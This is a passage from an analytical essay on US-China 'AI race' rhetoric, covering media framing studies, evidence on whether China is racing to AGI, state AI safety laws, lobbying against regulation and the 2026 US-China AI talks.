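Two CSET studies measured how often journalists used the language of competition. For the first, researchers searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. They sorted each use by whether it was meant to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the framing. Most often it was meant to explain, though the other two purposes were becoming more common. The share of AI articles that used the framing peaked in 2015, two years before China's national AI plan.

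For the second study, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, used a much larger collection from 325 American news sources. They counted an article under the competition frame if a mention of AI stood within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry". Of 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207 used at least one of the four frames they were looking for:

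| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

Even the competition frame appeared in only about 1.4% of the AI articles. The count is also a poor measure of talk about China, because it includes rivalry between companies. These articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation, and their largest single source was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. But the search would have missed any article that described a race without putting one of the chosen words right beside "AI". The figures don't cover the years after 2020, so the framing may be more or less common now.

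McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, argues that the AI race story appeals to Americans partly because it draws on old racial stereotypes. She followed coverage through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 and closely read the American articles. She found that they often described a clash between two civilisations, which makes cooperation look impossible, and revived the "Yellow Peril", the fear that Asian people will overrun the West. She compares this with the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s and with the 1982 murder of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American.

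A defender of race framing can object that a warning about China may be true even if some people like it for racist reasons. Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace whom Mecklin also quotes, rejects the term "arms race" but thinks an authoritarian China's rise could threaten free expression and democratic government. People can criticize a state's conduct in this way without racial stereotypes. McInerney's method also cannot show how common the stereotypes are, because she selected articles for close reading and did not count a representative sample. Her work is a good reason to check claims about China more carefully, which requires evidence about China.

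### Is China racing to AGI?

ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper on this subject is called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the case to a wider audience in *The Wire China*, writing that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The article in *Transformer* gives further evidence from a forthcoming paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh and three co-authors.

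Their first kind of evidence is official plans. AI+, China's main national plan for AI, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. Its goal is to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-author considers cautious. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it need not mean a machine that surpasses people.

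A government could keep an AGI project secret, as America did with the Manhattan Project, so public plans are only moderate evidence. The money and computing power would be harder to hide. The developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since China's biggest technology companies have far more to spend than Zhipu. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan cited a report that Alibaba would exceed an earlier plan to spend $50 billion on AI. Even so, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

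The gap in spending does not prove that China has chosen to stay out of the race. American export controls limit its access to advanced chips, so it could be trying to win and still spend less. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the five-year plan, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that the controls are pushing China towards policies for getting more out of the computing power it has.

Beijing's handling of scarce chips is more revealing. According to *Transformer*, it has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI by the American method would need to. Brookings reports that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that thought AGI was close and decisive would probably have taken every chip it could get, but one planning for a longer contest might accept a delay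 to stop depending on American suppliers.

The evidence for a race is better for companies. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and American Affairs reports that the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu have said their mission is to reach it by scaling up language models. Other prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

Some of these companies have also been accused of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chan thinks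 distillation probably explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

If the accusations are true, these companies badly want to keep up with the American frontier. Their copying would not show that they want AGI or that Beijing is directing them towards it, since a company that only wanted to sell a good chatbot would have the same reason to copy. Distillation also supports Arbel and Tokson's claim that a leader's advances leak to its rivals, and it is a better way to follow a leader than to overtake one.

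ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the race to AGI is between American companies. But if companies can race without a government project behind them, Chinese companies with the same goal are in that race too, even if they have less money and fewer chips. In a Hoover Institution paper (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. The evidence for the race among companies is much stronger. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim is most convincing if it means that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI, and they made it only about the present.

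### Which disagreements are about words

Some of these disputes would survive even if everybody had the same information, because the two sides use "race" differently. Others depend on evidence that governments and researchers could look for:

| Dispute | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is competition in AI an "arms race"? | Mostly words | Saying which weapons and which states the term covers |
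| Is it a race if speed harms the racer? | Words | Saying whether "race" means what people do or what their interests reward |
| Are Chinese companies' ambitions enough for a "race with China"? | Mostly words | Naming the companies or the government instead of "China" |
| Is Beijing racing to AGI? | Fact | Signs such as pooled computing power, a large state project or a rush to import chips |
| Do leads in AI last? | Fact | How long rivals take to match new models, and how widely they can afford to run them |
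| Could a lead become decisive? | Fact, but about the future | How fast AI improves itself, and whether nuclear deterrents still work against it |

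## The paper's alternatives and the course of policy since 2018

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggest replacing race rhetoric with three other ways of describing AI that could "foster collaboration and responsible progress". People could describe AI as a shared priority for the good of the world, as a field in which countries need to cooperate wherever safety is critical, or as a technology whose developers must earn public trust.

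### The advice to researchers

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also asked what AI researchers could do about the risks of a race. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, ÓhÉigeartaigh said that in an ideal world, he would want a globally cooperative venture to develop AGI safely and people everywhere to believe that they would share in the benefits. He suggested working on models for a joint AGI project and for an agreement to share the benefits. His open questions included "Alternatives to an 'arms race' framing?", about a year after he and Cave had presented three such alternatives.

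The simplest thing a researcher can do is stop using race rhetoric, but a researcher who leaves the word "China" out of a funding proposal may lose the money to one who includes it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Researchers' influence over their employers may also have weakened since Google's staff got it to leave Maven. The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Google has dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons and now says that "democracies should lead" in a global competition. Race rhetoric may have persuaded the company to change its policy, or given it a respectable reason for a change it already wanted.

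### Would the alternatives work?

Appeals to the global good were already popular when the paper came out. Hagendorff mentions "AI for Global Good", from a 2017 summit of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and an open letter in which many leading researchers said that AI should serve prosocial purposes. But almost anyone can agree to this, including a company that plans to skip some tests to launch before a rival.

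An agreement to share the benefits of AGI would be more specific. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it would make teams more careful, because losing would be less bad. But the promise to share has to come from the side that is likely to win. If the leader won't make it, the others can do little to change that by adopting the framing themselves.

Cooperation on safety is easier to act on. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), which draws on 714 policy documents, recommends that countries work together on one subject at a time, such as cybersecurity, environmental monitoring or healthcare, without first agreeing on broad principles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety research, some of which gives little competitive edge, so even rivals can share it, much as Boeing and Airbus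 share information about aviation safety. Examples include methods for evaluating risks and for verifying that others are doing what they promised.

A country that shares such work loses little if its rival shares nothing in return. However, the subjects on which countries can cooperate with little to lose don't usually drive a race. For example, a laboratory can publish an excellent test for dangerous behaviour and then give its own staff only two days to run it. The comparison with aircraft also leaves out the regulators, who can ground a Boeing or an Airbus, whereas nobody has that power over the United States and China. Cooperation on cybersecurity is even harder, because a government that finds a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying.

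Of the alternatives, public trust depends least on a foreign rival, since the reward comes from customers and voters at home. But any company can call itself responsible. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI described American-led AI as "built on democratic principles" while asking for relief from state regulation. Outsiders need some way to check such claims, such as reading a company's safety plans or auditing what it does. Even a well-audited company could fall behind a careless foreign one, so this framing will not reassure a government that thinks coming second means subordination.

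### Race rhetoric as an argument against regulation

Two arguments unrelated to AGI soon illustrated the paper's warning about governance. In April 2018, two months after the conference in New Orleans, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the US Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". According to Abiri, Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing also contained the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

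In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill, used the same argument. The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

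OpenAI's submission followed in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on a planned AI strategy. It mentioned China more than 30 times, and Transformer found that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also argued that state laws could "undermine" national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. But Abiri notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful AI systems quickly and to share classified intelligence about threats.

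The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its first sentence says that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance", and the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military.

When Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a variety of systems, he explicitly put speed before safety, which none of these documents does. In a passage quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people want. He was stating as policy the corner-cutting that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh feared, and he justified it by saying that military AI would be a race.

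### Did the argument change the result?

There is much stronger evidence that people made the race argument than that it decided any policy. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, his stated objection was about the bill's scope rather than China: it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. He may have had unstated reasons, but the veto alone is weak evidence that race rhetoric influences policy.

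OpenAI's submission probably did not set the direction of the Action Plan either, because Trump had already chosen it. He revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and a few days later he ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The companies submitted their comments in March, and Google quoted that phrase approvingly in its own. The comments may still have influenced the details, and years of earlier lobbying may have helped persuade the people around Trump.

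David Sacks, the White House adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. But R1 came out on the same day as the revocation, so it is unlikely to have prompted it, and the race looks more like a justification that officials found afterwards.

People have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted exports of advanced chips to keep China behind. Under Trump, the chipmaker Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Since either policy can be defended as a way to beat China, the choice between them depends on other factors, such as whether officials think AGI is close and which companies they listen to.

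The evidence of influence is better for the export controls themselves. The National Security Commission on AI recommended tighter controls in 2021, and Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind the controls of October 2022. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". This suggests that fear of losing a race shaped policy, though the fear could have come from intelligence about China as well as from rhetoric.

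### The state laws

If race rhetoric reliably defeated regulation, the United States would have few new AI safety laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives did pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. According to Lawfare, advertisements for a moratorium said that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The House measure did not become law, and three large states went on to regulate the most advanced AI. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main duties:

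| Bill or law | Main duties for large developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Test powerful models for safety before release | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
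| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Race rhetoric therefore does not make regulation impossible, even when the White House repeats it. The laws have also become stricter in some ways. New York has a shorter deadline than California, and Illinois was the first state to require audits.

A critic of race rhetoric can answer that the rhetoric weakened the laws without stopping them. California now requires companies to publish their safety plans, whereas SB 1047 would have required tests. New York's law applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of any such company's revenue. Testing this answer would require comparing each bill's drafts with its final text and finding out which changes opponents won by talking about China,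 since legislators also weaken bills for ordinary reasons such as cost.

### Would fewer rules help a country win?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind these campaigns, that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He asks whether giving up regulation would make a country safer, not whether "arms race" is a good metaphor, and finds that the answer depends on three assumptions.

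The first is that a lead will last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would permanently give up safety for an advantage that lasts months. This is a good objection to anyone who cares only about having the best model, but it is weaker against someone who cares about computing power, where America's advantage has been larger.

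The second assumption is that rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri thinks well-designed rules often help innovation, but much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such regulation generally had only small effects on competitiveness. AI could be different, because a two-month delay matters more to a company whose product will be out of date in six months than to a steelworks.

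Finally, the extra speed has to make the country safer overall. Abiri expects it to make the country less safe. He argues that without safeguards, AI will first make it easier to spread disinformation and later to make biological weapons, and that companies will eventually deploy AGI that nobody can control.

His first and last points are in some tension. If AI capabilities spread to other countries within months, rules for American developers can delay misuse by only a matter of months. But some of the safeguards he wants to keep do not depend on who built the model. For example, if companies that make DNA to order have to screen those orders, the screening can stop a terrorist whether he used a Chinese model or an American one.

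Abiri sees a similar sacrifice in China. The government's final rules for generative AI in July 2023 dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, and Reuters judged them "far less onerous". They kept security assessments and strict limits on content. He acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's motives is more circumstantial, since the government does not debate such rules in public.

American rhetoric may also make it harder for people in China to argue for stricter rules. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and one Chinese participant said that its first line made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is direct testimony that one country's rhetoric can affect safety in the other.

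### Talks and a delay in 2026

Earlier in 2026, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Yet the Wall Street Journal soon reported that the American and Chinese governments might hold official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

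Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. AI was one of several subjects, along with tolls on international waterways and Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

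A channel for communicating about incidents is close to the second of the paper's alternatives, and two governments can use one while still competing. It does not limit how fast either builds AI, but it could help keep either from mistaking an accident for an attack, a mistake that is one way a security dilemma can end in war.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This may not help, because officials who get used to the new term may come to think they are competing for a bigger prize.

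The agreement is still good evidence against the strongest version of the critique, that race rhetoric makes cooperation impossible, because the administration that agreed to it had announced a race for "global dominance" fourteen months earlier. The agreement cannot show whether the two countries would have started talking sooner, or agreed on more, without the rhetoric.

The other surprise came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has often warned against a Chinese lead. He told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", and he has called for tighter export controls. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier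 models until its misuse filters improved.

Someone who wants American companies to slow down also has a reason to want China further behind, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken. A critic would say that trying to keep China behind makes it hurry.

Anthropic's delay shows that a company in an actual race can still choose to slow down, though the effect may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

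### The Cambridge essays and the case for alarm

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology that Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published in June 2026, returns to the 2018 argument. According to its summary, Verity Harding, who directs the school's AI & Geopolitics Project, accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI but objects to calling the competition an arms race, because the term encourages nationalism, sidelines middle powers such as Britain and leaves less room for collaboration. Lawrence Freedman adds that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as much as real strategic need does. The lobbying over SB 1047 and the Action Plan fits his description.

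According to Computer Weekly, Harding would rather compare AI to the space race, which she sees as a rivalry that diplomacy brought under rules. *Against the new space race* argued that this comparison makes people think in zero-sum terms. There is some historical support for both views, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 while they were still racing to the Moon.

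Former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono warns in the same collection that middle powers can lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. A defender of race rhetoric could make nearly the same argument, since talk of falling behind is a good way to get a complacent government to act.

Race rhetoric can also help companies raise money. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more spending to counter China. Scale AI won a defence contract worth $249 million in 2022. The timing does not prove that the companies' warnings caused the increase.

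Military AI contracts may make a country more secure, but they do not necessarily pay for research on keeping AI under control. Race rhetoric could also support safety measures, as long as they help the country win. According to Abiri, Democrats in Congress have argued that well-designed guardrails would strengthen America's lead in AI. A government that fears sabotage or theft by China also has a good reason to protect its laboratories and test their systems. But when a test would delay an important model by three months, the same rhetoric becomes a reason to skip it.
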